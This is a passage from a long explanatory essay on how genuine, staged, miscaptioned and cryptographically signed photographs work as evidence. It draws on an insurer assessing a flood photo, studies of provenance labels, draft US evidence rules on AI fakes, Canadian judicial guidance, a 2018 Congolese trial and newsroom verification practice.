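The order in which Fenton took the two photographs also doesn't explain why he would have put cannonballs on the road. Purcell thinks he wanted the road to look as dangerous as it felt, while Morris says he doesn't know. Whether the picture is deceptive depends on its caption. "Russian guns fired on this valley" would be true of either photograph, but "the road as I found it" would be false of the one with cannonballs on the road.

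An insurer can use Purcell's method if she has more than one photo. Suppose the householder sends two, one with the carpet on the step and one without, and the river gauge shows that the water fell all afternoon. The water reaches the third row of bricks in the photo with the bare step, but only the first row, below a damp band, in the photo with the carpet. The carpet was therefore put there after the water had begun to drop. As with the cannonballs, the order of the photos doesn't show why the carpet was moved, because an honest householder also drags her wet carpet outside once the water goes down. The insurer could then look for a tide mark in the hall to check whether the flood came indoors.

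### Framing, distance and timing

A photographer can also mislead without touching anything in the scene. Suppose the river flooded only a 12-metre dip in Mill Street. From 40 metres away, a phone's main camera covers a width of about 60 metres, so the photo would show a large puddle in a dry street. A lens with five times the magnification covers 12 metres at that distance, so the puddle would fill the width of the frame, and the viewer might assume that the water continued beyond it.

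Where the photographer stands matters too. The height of an object in a picture follows from

height in the picture = focal length × real height / distance

Suppose a river runs 50 metres beyond the last house, and a tree on its bank is as tall as the house. From 10 metres in front of the house, the tree is 60 metres away and looks a sixth as tall as the house. From 100 metres in front, the tree is 150 metres away and looks two thirds as tall, so the river seems to run just behind the house. Focal length doesn't affect these ratios, because it enlarges the house and the tree equally. The photographer shrinks the apparent gap by moving back, and a longer lens keeps the house large in the frame, so viewers don't notice how far away she was.

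An insurer who suspects that an iPhone reference image was tightly cropped could ask for the undeveloped negative, which may contain the full frame but not anything outside it.

The photographer also chooses when to take the picture. A lorry driving through shallow water pushes a wave against the doors, and a picture taken in that second shows water at the letterboxes, though it was there only briefly. Rini describes a photo from late 2019 in which Joe Biden appeared to be sucking his wife's finger at a campaign rally. People knew to look for a video of the same moment, which turned out to be only slightly less odd. A few seconds of signed video of the flooded street would show the wave falling back.

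Video can also mislead by leaving out what happened before or after the recording. Abraham Zapruder's film of the assassination of John F. Kennedy helped investigators check conflicting witness accounts. The journalist Max Holland has theorized, as Rini mentions, that the first shot came before Zapruder started filming. The official investigators assumed the film covered all three shots, and their attempts to fit them into it produced contradictions that conspiracy theorists seized on. If Holland is right, an authentic film misled people about something that happened just before it began.

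Every photographer leaves things out, so a tight frame isn't evidence of dishonesty. The householder may have zoomed in to show her own front door. What the frame leaves out matters most when somebody uses the photo to show that something was absent or widespread. A picture of water outside number 14 is good evidence about that house but weak evidence about number 40.

### Genuine photographs with false captions

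If the insurer will accept her description, the householder doesn't need to arrange or select anything. She can photograph the water from a burst main and write "River flood, Mill Street", or photograph a neighbour's ruined kitchen and call it her own.

Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *AMMeBa*, measured how common false descriptions of images had been up to November 2023. The team, mostly from Google, had 83 people classify false or misleading claims from about 136,000 English-language fact checks. In recent years about 80% of the claims relied on a picture, video or recording. For images, the raters also recorded how each had been made misleading. The most common method at every date with enough data was to pair an image, often unaltered, with a false statement about it, which the team calls a context manipulation. The other two main methods were sharing a false written claim as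 an image and, least common of the three, altering or generating the image.

The team divided false context into date, place, identity and circumstance, though about 40% of cases fitted none of these. Signed capture can help with the date if the original still carries its manifest, because anyone can compare the caption with the signed time. It helps less with the place, since signed coordinates may be missing or wrong. It can't help with identity, such as whose kitchen this is, or with circumstance, such as where the water came from. One of the team's examples of an altered image shows a flooded subway with a shark added. A signature check would expose the added shark but not a wrong explanation of the flood.

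In most cases of false context, the team found the false description written on the image itself. Adding words to a signed photo breaks the signature, so anyone who wants to keep the badge has to put the false caption beside the photo.

These figures are limited because fact-checkers choose what to check and the collection ended before image generators reached their present quality. The latest European counts show that AI has become a substantial part of the problem but still a minority. In February 2026, 211 of 1,253 fact-checking articles, about 17%, concerned content made or altered with AI, according to the European Digital Media Observatory, which gathers fact-checkers' figures (EDMO, 2026). EDMO's *Monthly Report no. 1* (2026), published in July, gives 210 of 1,361, or 15%. The other 85% includes false statements with no picture, so it is not a count of miscaptioned photos. Miscaptioned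 photos remain common in a crisis. During this year's war between Iran and the US and Israel, people shared old, unrelated photos as pictures of destruction in Tel Aviv, Dubai and Riyadh, as EDMO (2026) reported in April.

### What photographs are evidence of

Philosophers have long disagreed about why a photograph is better evidence than a drawing. Computers can now generate photographs, and how much of that evidential value a signature could restore depends on which explanation is right.

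In *Transparent Pictures*, Walton (1984) argues that photographs are transparent, meaning that people literally see things through them, as they do through a telescope or in a mirror. On this view, someone looking at an old family photo sees her dead ancestor. A photograph depends on the scene, so the picture would have been different if the ancestor had smiled. A careful painting may also depend on its subject, but only through what the painter believed was there. Walton also points out that viewers of photographs tend to confuse things that really look alike, just as they do in ordinary vision.

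If Walton is right, an insurer looking at the photo of the scrapped car sees the car itself, and she mistakes it for the householder's for the same reason a passer-by would. Staging therefore doesn't make a photograph less transparent in his sense. Somebody standing on Fenton's road after the cannonballs were moved would have been misled in the same way as somebody looking at his picture.

Gregory Currie and Noël Carroll object that a person who sees a thing normally knows roughly where it is in relation to herself, but a photograph doesn't give her that information. Walton replies that a person can see a carnation through a long series of mirrors without having any idea where it is.

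In *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs* (2004), Cohen and Meskin rejected the objection in that form but kept its central idea. They argue that seeing requires a process that carries information about where the object is, not any particular belief, since a sceptic who doubts that there is a carnation in front of her still sees it. This information is a reliable connection, like the one between a thermometer and the temperature of its room, and it exists whether or not anyone believes in it. If someone moves the carnation, its image in the mirrors changes. If the insurer carries the flood photo across town, her position relative to Mill Street changes but the photo stays the same. So she can see an object through mirrors but not through a photograph.

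Some philosophers still defend Walton. *Some Photographic Images Are Transparent* (Moon 2018) answers the argument from spatial information, and *Seeing Through Photographs* (2021) argues that photographs have all the essential properties of transparent materials. A signed geotag wouldn't settle the dispute. Currie accepts that a viewer who knows where and when a photo was taken can work out where the scene lies. Cohen and Meskin reply that the viewer infers this herself, and that the photograph still carries no information about where the scene is in relation to her.

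Cohen and Meskin argue that photographs carry information about how things look and, unlike mirrors, can supply it to somebody who is nowhere near the scene. An accurate portrait can do this too, so one might object that portraits should count as equally good evidence. Cohen and Meskin answer that viewers can recognise a photograph as a photograph and believe that photographs in general are reliable about appearances. Viewers usually can't tell an accurate portrait from a flattering one, so they class both as paintings and stay cautious. Bird-watchers trust the illustrations in field guides for the same reason people trust photographs: they recognise the type and expect it to be accurate. The special standing of photographs therefore depends on habits and history, and it could disappear.

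Realistic generated images threaten viewers' ability to recognise photographs as a type. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) quotes the philosopher Don Fallis, who said that if convincing fakes became cheap, photographs would be "no more probative, than a drawing". Signatures are a good remedy for this loss because they mark out a recognisable type, signed photographs, whose members usually do carry information about how things looked. Cohen and Meskin's account allows for occasional failures within a type, so one forged Pixel photo wouldn't ruin it, but frequent forgeries would, for example if many people used a one-click exploit. Even if forgeries stay rare, signatures restore only the information that a camera can record. A photograph can show how high the brown water came, but it may not show whether the water came from the river.

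Rini examines how recordings support testimony, meaning what people tell one another. Recordings sometimes correct a false statement directly, as the White House tapes did when Richard Nixon denied any part in the Watergate cover-up. More often, she argues, they keep people honest because anyone describing a public event knows that somebody may have filmed it. She calls this an epistemic backstop. She worries less that people will believe fakes than that they will stop believing genuine recordings, which would let a liar caught on film dismiss the film as fake.

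Some object that testimony has survived a century of known photo doctoring and decades of Photoshop. Rini replies that people could check doubtful still photographs against video, which until recently nobody could fake to order. In 2016, Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter and pointed out that no camera had captured it. Reporters then found two videos of the incident from different angles. Such confirmation is convincing only while nobody can fake a second video overnight. Others say that people should never have relied so heavily on recordings. Rini thinks this demands near-perfect evidence, which would leave people knowing much less, and warns that a society unused to doing without recordings would adapt badly.

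A signature restores part of this backstop. If a councillor insists that Mill Street stayed dry, people can correct him with a signed photo, which he can't simply call AI-generated. He could still claim that somebody had hacked the phone, but he would have to explain how. The deterrent depends on how many bystanders carry devices that sign photos, and on whether the signatures survive long enough for anyone to check them. But once people expect a signature, a liar may find it easier to dismiss genuine footage from an older phone.

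The trust that a signature restores also differs from ordinary trust in photographs. Rini discusses Dan Cavedon-Taylor's argument that people normally believe a photograph by default, much as they believe their eyes, but judge a painting as they would judge a person's word. Cavedon-Taylor adds that if manipulation destroys that default, a viewer needs positive reasons to think a photograph is reliable, and her knowledge depends on inference. A signature is one such reason. The insurer who accepts the flood photo because Google certified the phone is relying on Google's word to infer that the photo is reliable.

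Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* explains that the viewer of a recording doesn't depend on the person who made it, who may not have noticed what the viewer sees. This advantage of ordinary photographs also applies to signed ones. For example, a householder may sincerely blame the river for a flood, while the insurer spots water spouting from a broken main at the edge of the frame.

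### How people read the labels

The caption "River flood, Mill Street" is someone's claim about the photo, and a signature on the photo doesn't make that claim more reliable. Viewers may still trust the caption more when a badge appears next to it.

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, came closest to testing this. They showed 595 people in the US and UK an imitation Twitter feed and asked how much they trusted each picture or video and how much they believed the accompanying claim. Participants then saw the same feed with C2PA-style records they could open, and rated everything again. Some items were honest, some were deceptively edited, and others were genuine media with false captions.

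The records worked best on composites, which combine material from several sources. Participants trusted and believed composites less when the record revealed the combination. For other items, trust and belief rose in some cases and fell in others, and participants sometimes became more doubtful of honest items. An incomplete or invalid record also lowered belief in the claim, even when it was true, although a broken record isn't evidence that a caption is false. The researchers concluded that people confuse the reliability of a record with the reliability of the content. The same confusion could make people more likely to believe a false caption beside a valid signature, but the mixed results don't show how often that happens.

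In a larger experiment on labels for AI images, *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the EU and US to judge news posts as true or false. Each post paired a true or false claim with an AI-generated or human-made image. One group saw no labels, a second saw accurate AI labels, and a third saw labels with some mistakes.

Labels helped people reject false claims beside AI images, but only slightly. People judged 84.9% of these claims correctly when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. The two groups that saw labels were also more likely to believe false claims beside human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims beside AI images. On a scale of how well people could separate true claims from false ones, where zero means not at all, those without labels averaged 0.47 and those with labels 0.41. The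 difference is small, but it means labels did not improve judgement overall. People seem to have taken the label as a sign of whether the claim was true, when it described only how the picture was made.

The participants who believed more false claims were reacting to a missing warning. A badge reading "captured with a camera" is a positive signal and could have a stronger effect, though the experiment didn't test one. The missing warning increased belief in false claims attached to human-made images but not in true ones, so the harm fell on the case that matters here, a real photo with a false story.

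*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews earlier work that distinguishes labels describing how an image was made from labels warning that it may mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels about AI origin alone did little to change whether people intended to engage with them. Warnings about harm, alone or combined with origin labels, were better at discouraging sharing. A camera's signature can support only a label about how the image was made, so someone who knows the facts has to add any warning that it may mislead.

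Publicity for these systems can encourage the confusion. Golaszewski and colleagues write that C2PA was not designed to determine authenticity and that its advocates have sometimes overstated what it delivers. Apple's advertising, which Gregory quotes, accurately promises to verify "exactly what the camera sensor saw", but it also makes a broader promise about authenticity, which an insurer could easily take to cover the flood as well as the photograph.

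An insurer that commissions its own claims software can reduce the risk through the page layout. The page could show the device, the time window and the signature check result together, and put the householder's description in a separate box labelled with the householder's name, followed by a question about where the water came from.

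## Signed photographs in courts and newsrooms

If the insurer refuses to pay and the householder sues, the court has to decide whether her photo is authentic, meaning that it is what she says it is, and how much weight to give it in light of the other evidence. Whether the river flooded her house is a separate question, which the judge or jury decides from all the evidence. A court can accept the photo as authentic and still find that a burst main caused the damage.

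### Getting the photo admitted

In an American federal court, Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence would require the householder to provide only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the photo is what she says it is. She wouldn't have to convince the judge that it is genuine. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules, calls this a low standard.

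The usual way to meet the standard is to call a witness who knows the scene. A neighbour can testify that the photograph shows Mill Street and that the water was that high on the afternoon of 3 March. Courts have admitted unsigned photographs this way for generations.

Rule 902 lists items that a party can authenticate without a live witness. Two paragraphs that took effect in December 2017 suit signed photos. Rule 902(13) covers records from an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, if a process of digital identification, usually a hash comparison, shows that the copy matches. Both require a certification signed by a qualified person, and the other side must get written notice and a fair chance to challenge it.

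A forensic examiner could certify under Rule 902(14) that the JPEG of the flood in court has the same hash as the one on the householder's phone. That would show that nobody altered the picture on its way through the insurer's computers. A certification under Rule 902(13) could explain how the phone signs photos and how the checking software verifies them. Its author would have to swear that the system produces an accurate result, which Buchanan's forgeries make difficult. A careful examiner would certify only that the check correctly reports which key signed which file, which covers claims 1 and 2.

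A certification replaces the witness only for proving authenticity. Under the official note to Rule 902(13), which Furman quotes, the other side can still object that the information is unreliable. The caption "River flood, Mill Street" is an out-of-court statement, so unless an exception applied, the hearsay rule would keep the householder from using it to prove where the water came from, even if the phone's signature covered it. She would have to testify to that herself, and the insurer's lawyer could then ask her about the water main.

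The Federal Rules of Evidence don't always separate authenticity from accuracy. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate the output of a process by showing that the process gives accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, discusses a memo to the committee about the criticism that this wording conflates authentication with reliability. According to the memo, deleting the rule could have unintended consequences for simple machine-generated evidence.

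### The American draft rules on AI

Furman's committee has spent three years on two problems with AI evidence, but no rule on either was in force by late 2026.

The committee's proposed Rule 707 covers AI output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it, such as a program's conclusion that a doctor missed a diagnosis. The party offering such output would have to show that it meets the standards for expert testimony. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A year later, after mixed comments, the committee redrafted the rule to ordinarily require the party to call an expert, then held the new version back. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version was more than three years away.

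Rule 707 would probably not apply to the flood photo or to the signature check, which is fixed arithmetic. But the redraft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, which would include a recapture detector. An insurer who wanted to tell a jury that software had found the photo probably showed a screen would normally need an expert to explain the error rate. That would protect honest householders, since most flags are false alarms when recaptures are rare.

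The committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) for deepfakes. Anyone who alleges that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to show the judge that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual.

Under this draft, an insurer's challenge would fail if she merely argued that anyone can generate a flood these days. She would need specific evidence, such as a neighbour's photo of a dry street from the same hour. If she had that, the householder could no longer rely only on the neighbour who recognises Mill Street. In its note, the committee explains that someone who knows a scene may sincerely mistake a fake for the real thing. A signature would help the householder most at this point, because it is evidence about the file that doesn't depend on a witness recognising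 the scene. Certifying the photo under Rule 902 would not exempt it from the challenge, since the draft covers certified items too.

The draft applies only to fabrication by generative AI, though the committee wants advice on whether to extend it to all AI. A photo of a carpet draped over the step, or of the right flood taken on the wrong date, would only have to meet the ordinary low standard.

The committee decided in May 2026 to keep the text ready without proposing it, because courts had seen so few cases. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, 15 judges reported having dealt with deepfake issues, out of 931 according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026). The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether either rule was needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions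 for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The count of fifteen includes only the problems that judges noticed. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which prosecutors indicted someone based on convincing recordings that an informant had fabricated, perhaps without AI. The government later dropped the case and gave no explanation on the docket. The committee learned of it only because a judge mentioned it in a survey response.

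The existing rules also depend on people being able to recognise a fake when they examine one. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises a study in which 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, sorted 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts into authentic and AI-generated. Overall they did slightly worse than chance. They accepted fake images too readily and rejected genuine video too readily, and legal training made no difference. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier propose a test much like Rule 901(c) that routinely includes inquiries into a file's origin and treats no single tool as decisive. A signature check fits that role well because it tests a file's origin, which jurors are bad at judging by eye. Jurors would still have to decide the questions about the householder and the river, as juries always have.

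### Guidance for Canadian judges

Canada has so far relied more on advice to judges than on new rules. On 20 October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, released non-binding guidance on digital media evidence (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). Ontario is going further and drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

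Lee (2026), a defence lawyer, explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* that the Council asks judges to keep authentication, reliability and weight separate. The Council also distinguishes a challenge to a file from a challenge to what the file shows. Logs, metadata and storage records can help show that nobody changed a recording after the device saved it, but not that the content was real. This is the gap between claim 1 and the claims after it, which signing inside the sensor narrows but does not close.

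Judges should also ask who is vouching for the file. A witness who says "I received this video from another person" has shown only that she possesses it. The Council treats a missing witness as a reason to give evidence less weight and examine its source more closely, not as an automatic bar. If the householder's nephew had downloaded the flood photo from a neighbourhood chat group, the judge would learn more about its origin from a valid signature than from him. But only someone who had been in Mill Street could say what the water was doing when the picture was taken.

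The Council regards commercial deepfake detectors as useful for screening but too unreliable to be conclusive. It encourages parties to preserve files in their original format and disclose them early. Keeping the original file matters for signed photos because a screenshot in the court bundle has no signature to check.

### The Congolese trial of 2018

In 2012 a rebel militia attacked the villages of Kamananga and Lumenje, in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and killed 48 people. On 21 September 2018 a military tribunal in Bukavu sentenced two of its commanders to life in prison for murder and torture as crimes against humanity, along with pillage and arson. *New technology used in Congolese trial for first time*, a report on the website JusticeInfo, describes the trial as the first for mass crimes in a Congolese court to use audiovisual evidence. Investigators had taken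 some of the photos and videos with a phone app called eyeWitness to Atrocities.

The app stores each picture with the time, the phone's position and details of nearby phone masts and Wi-Fi networks. It also calculates a hash and sends the file to an archive that the organisation controls. A lawyer can then show that the picture in court matches the one that left the phone. The method doesn't rely on a key in the phone's hardware, so it isn't signed capture. A court has to trust the app and the people who keep the archive, much as it trusts a police evidence room.

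The app came out in 2015, three years after the attacks, so its images could show only the villages and whatever traces of the killings remained there. Daniele Perissi of TRIAL International, a Swiss group that supported the victims, told JusticeInfo that such images are sometimes judges' only "virtual access" to a crime scene far from the court. Location matters most for that purpose, and the app's data helped confirm where the images were taken.

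It is harder to say how much the judges relied on the pictures. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Pro Bono Project Leads to Crimes Against Humanity Ruling in the DRC* (2018) calls the app's footage central to the convictions, but the firm's lawyers had worked on the app from the beginning. *Use of Video Evidence leads to Justice in Democratic Republic of Congo*, from Gregory's group WITNESS, which had also worked on the case, says only that the victims' side submitted video as incriminating evidence. TRIAL International's *Kamananga and Lumenje* (2019) credits cooperation among all three organisations with helping the victims' lawyers collect verified footage and photos.

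One hundred victims of the militia were also parties to the case, and the tribunal awarded them reparations of between $5,000 and $25,000 each. A picture of a village taken several years later cannot identify who gave the orders in 2012, so that had to be established by other evidence, presumably above all from people who had been there. The images could support the victims' descriptions of the place, and the descriptions explained why the place mattered.

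Investigators who collect material from the internet now have a common standard, the Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations. The Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN human rights office published it in 2020, too late for the Congolese lawyers to follow it. It covers publicly available material, which the app's footage was not, but its approach to verification can also be applied to such footage. An investigator analyses the source, the file's technical properties and the picture's content, and compares the results.

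For the flood photo, the source is a householder who stands to gain from a payout. The technical analysis covers the signature, the certificate and the timestamps, while the content analysis compares the doorsteps, house numbers and water levels with the real street. The signature helps mostly with the technical analysis. The protocol also has investigators record a hash, the web address and the time when they collect an item. The hash lets them detect any later change to the item, but they still need to investigate its earlier history.

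### What newsrooms check

A news agency faces the insurer's problem many times an hour, with less time to solve it. Pictures from its own photographers are easier to check, because an editor knows the photographers and can phone them. But these pictures still change before publication, so Starling Lab's project with Canon and Reuters tracked each one from signing in the camera through editing in the newsroom. Each time an editor changed a caption or adjusted a photo, software connected to the newsroom's picture system added an entry to the C2PA record and anchored it in a public ledger. An outsider could then see that the published picture was a crop of a signed original, and see the order of the changes.

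Sony tested its in-camera signatures with the Associated Press in 2023, including whether they survived the captioning software that press photographers use. It added video support in November 2025. According to Sports Video Group's *Sony Electronics Launches Industry First Video-Compatible Camera Authenticity Solution for News Media*, an editor can trim a recording without losing the signature. This matters to broadcasters, who almost never show a whole clip. The announcement also mentions video verification experiments with the BBC's research department but gives no numbers, so it is little help in judging how often the checks fail.

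The BBC has also attached C2PA records to some of its published material since 2024 to show readers how its journalists verified a picture. The newsroom signs these records to vouch for its own checks, whereas a camera's signature covers only what the camera did.

By 2026 Sony offered two tools for different stages of a newsroom's work, described in TV Technology's *Key Components of Sony's Camera Authenticity Solution Now Support Video*. Camera Verify, then in a test version for selected news organisations, gave a picture or video a web link where others could see the verification results. A separate kit runs on the newsroom's own computers and checks whether incoming files contain a camera signature, so that staff can sort them quickly. Finding a signature doesn't establish that it is valid. If editors opened the signed files first and ran out of time, they might not reach a bystander's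 unsigned phone video of a flood, even if it was more newsworthy than the signed pictures.

Suppose a picture desk receives the Mill Street photo from a freelance photographer with a Sony camera, and it passes every automatic check. An editor still has to find out whether this is Mill Street, whether the water came from the river, and whether the caption is true of the whole street or only one dip in it. She may want the frames before and after. She also has to consider whether the picture identifies someone in her nightdress who would not want it published, which no verification system checks. For most of this she uses the telephone, maps and other people's pictures, as she would for an unsigned photo.

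The signature saves time in one respect. When an agency distributes a photo to hundreds of newspapers, each can check that it has the agency's version without calling the agency. If a hoaxer circulates a flood photo altered to show higher water, any newspaper can detect that it doesn't match the agency's version.

### The words on the label

Readers see only a few words beside the picture, and those words often imply a broader check than the one that was done.

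| Wording | Used by | What the check supports | What a reader may hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Trusted" | C2PA checking tools | The file is unchanged and a recognised product signed it (claims 1 and 2) | The picture's story is reliable |
| "Captured with a camera" | YouTube, Sony | A camera's key signed the file, and probably its sensor recorded the scene (claims 2 and 3) | The camera was at the event |
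| "Exactly what the camera sensor saw" | Apple | The pixels came from the sensor (claim 3) | What an onlooker would have seen |
| "Real-life subject" | Sony | The camera faced something with depth (claim 4) | The event was real |

The label "Captured with a camera" can mislead whether it is true or false. On Buchanan's YouTube video, it was false about his phone, because no sensor in the phone had recorded the footage. It would be true of a photograph of a television, but a viewer could still wrongly believe that Mill Street was under water.

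Sony's "real-life subject" addresses that second problem, because its depth check looks for a flat screen. But "real-life" usually means the opposite of staged or fictional, and a film set or a carpet soaked with a hose is also a three-dimensional subject. Sports Video Group's version for video, "actual, existing subjects", has the same flaw, since the friend kneeling in knee-deep water exists. Sony's phrase "a real, three-dimensional subject", on the same page, is more exact because "three-dimensional" describes the test. The footnote that Camera Verify doesn't test what people claim a photo shows is also accurate, but few people who see a shared picture will read it.

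The photographer chooses which results appear in a Camera Verify report, apart from some compulsory items. If a report shows no capture time, a client can't tell whether the camera didn't record one or the photographer left it out, so an insurer should ask for the full report.

A newspaper could separate these claims much as the insurer's claims page would. It might print this under the flood photo: "A Sony camera recorded this three-dimensional scene on 3 March. The photographer says it shows river flooding in Mill Street. Our reporter confirmed the street." This caption is longer and less impressive than a badge, but readers could see which part to doubt.

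### Photographs without a signature

Most genuine photographs have no signature, either because the device didn't make one or because a website or messaging app removed it. A missing signature is therefore poor evidence that a photograph is fake.

Suppose 1 in 100 flood photos sent to an insurer is fake, no fake carries a valid signature, and 2% of genuine photos do. A missing signature then multiplies the odds of a fake by 1/0.98, or about 1.02, which raises the chance that the photo is fake from 1% to 1.02%. If 90% of genuine photos were signed, the multiplier would be 1/0.10, or 10, and the chance of a fake would rise to about 9%. About ten out of eleven unsigned photos would still be genuine, and most of those would probably come from people with old phones.

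The insurer can learn more from a missing signature in a particular case. If a householder with a Pixel 10 sends four signed photos of her hall and one unsigned photo of the street, the insurer has reason to ask why. Her son may have taken the fifth picture and sent it through a messaging app, so the insurer should ask for the original file before drawing any conclusion.

People who want to dismiss genuine footage can point to its missing signature. Lawyers call this tactic the deepfake defence, and they call the benefit that liars get from public doubt the liar's dividend. Defence lawyers have begun to use the tactic, according to the National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*. In Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025), the image forensics expert Hany Farid gives the example of genuine police body-camera footage,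 and thinks people who distrust the police could believe a false claim that it was tampered with.

Courts have a reasonable answer to unsupported claims that evidence is fake. The International Bar Association's *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI* reports that an Ontario judge in *R. v. Medow* took judicial notice that deepfakes are widespread, meaning that he accepted it without proof. According to Lee, he still rejected unsupported claims that somebody had manipulated body-camera footage. Furman's report cites two similar American decisions. In one, an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily anyone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In the other, a court overturned a verdict after defence counsel had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were manufactured.

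These decisions protect unsigned evidence against unsupported claims that it is fake. They help less when an opponent points to a specific problem, even though such problems often have innocent explanations. Lee lists a missing original and gaps in a file's history among the grounds that could support a challenge in Canada. Any video that reached a lawyer through relatives and a messaging app has both. A police force can produce the logs for its cameras, while a bystander who filmed an arrest may have lost the phone. Brinsa worries that whoever holds a file's history will win, and here the better-equipped side would have an advantage unrelated to which recording is true.

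Gregory's group first saw the opposite danger, that people would deny real footage, and in 2014 it argued publicly that every camera should have a mode to help people answer such denials. Both worries are sound. Signed capture helps the witnesses who have it, but as it becomes more familiar, it also becomes easier to ask other witnesses why they don't. How much this harms them depends largely on whether editors, insurers and judges treat a signature as a bonus or a requirement.

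Accepting only device-signed photographs would currently exclude nearly everyone. Apple's mode needs a current Pro iPhone and was unavailable in the European Union in October. Nikon's photographers lost their service altogether. A photographer with a compatible Sony camera pays about $121 a year for the signing licence and the basic reporting plan, though occasional users can get one report a month free with the licence. The villagers of Kamananga would have had none of these. An app that runs on an ordinary phone, with an organisation to look after the files, gives less protection against a technically skilled forger but is available to many more people.

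An insurer who accepted only signed photos would also encourage honest recaptures, like the one made with the sister's Pixel. It is better to use signed photos to corroborate unsigned ones. If a neighbour's signed photo of Mill Street shows the water at the same row of bricks as the householder's unsigned photo, it supports hers, even though she took it on a ten-year-old phone.
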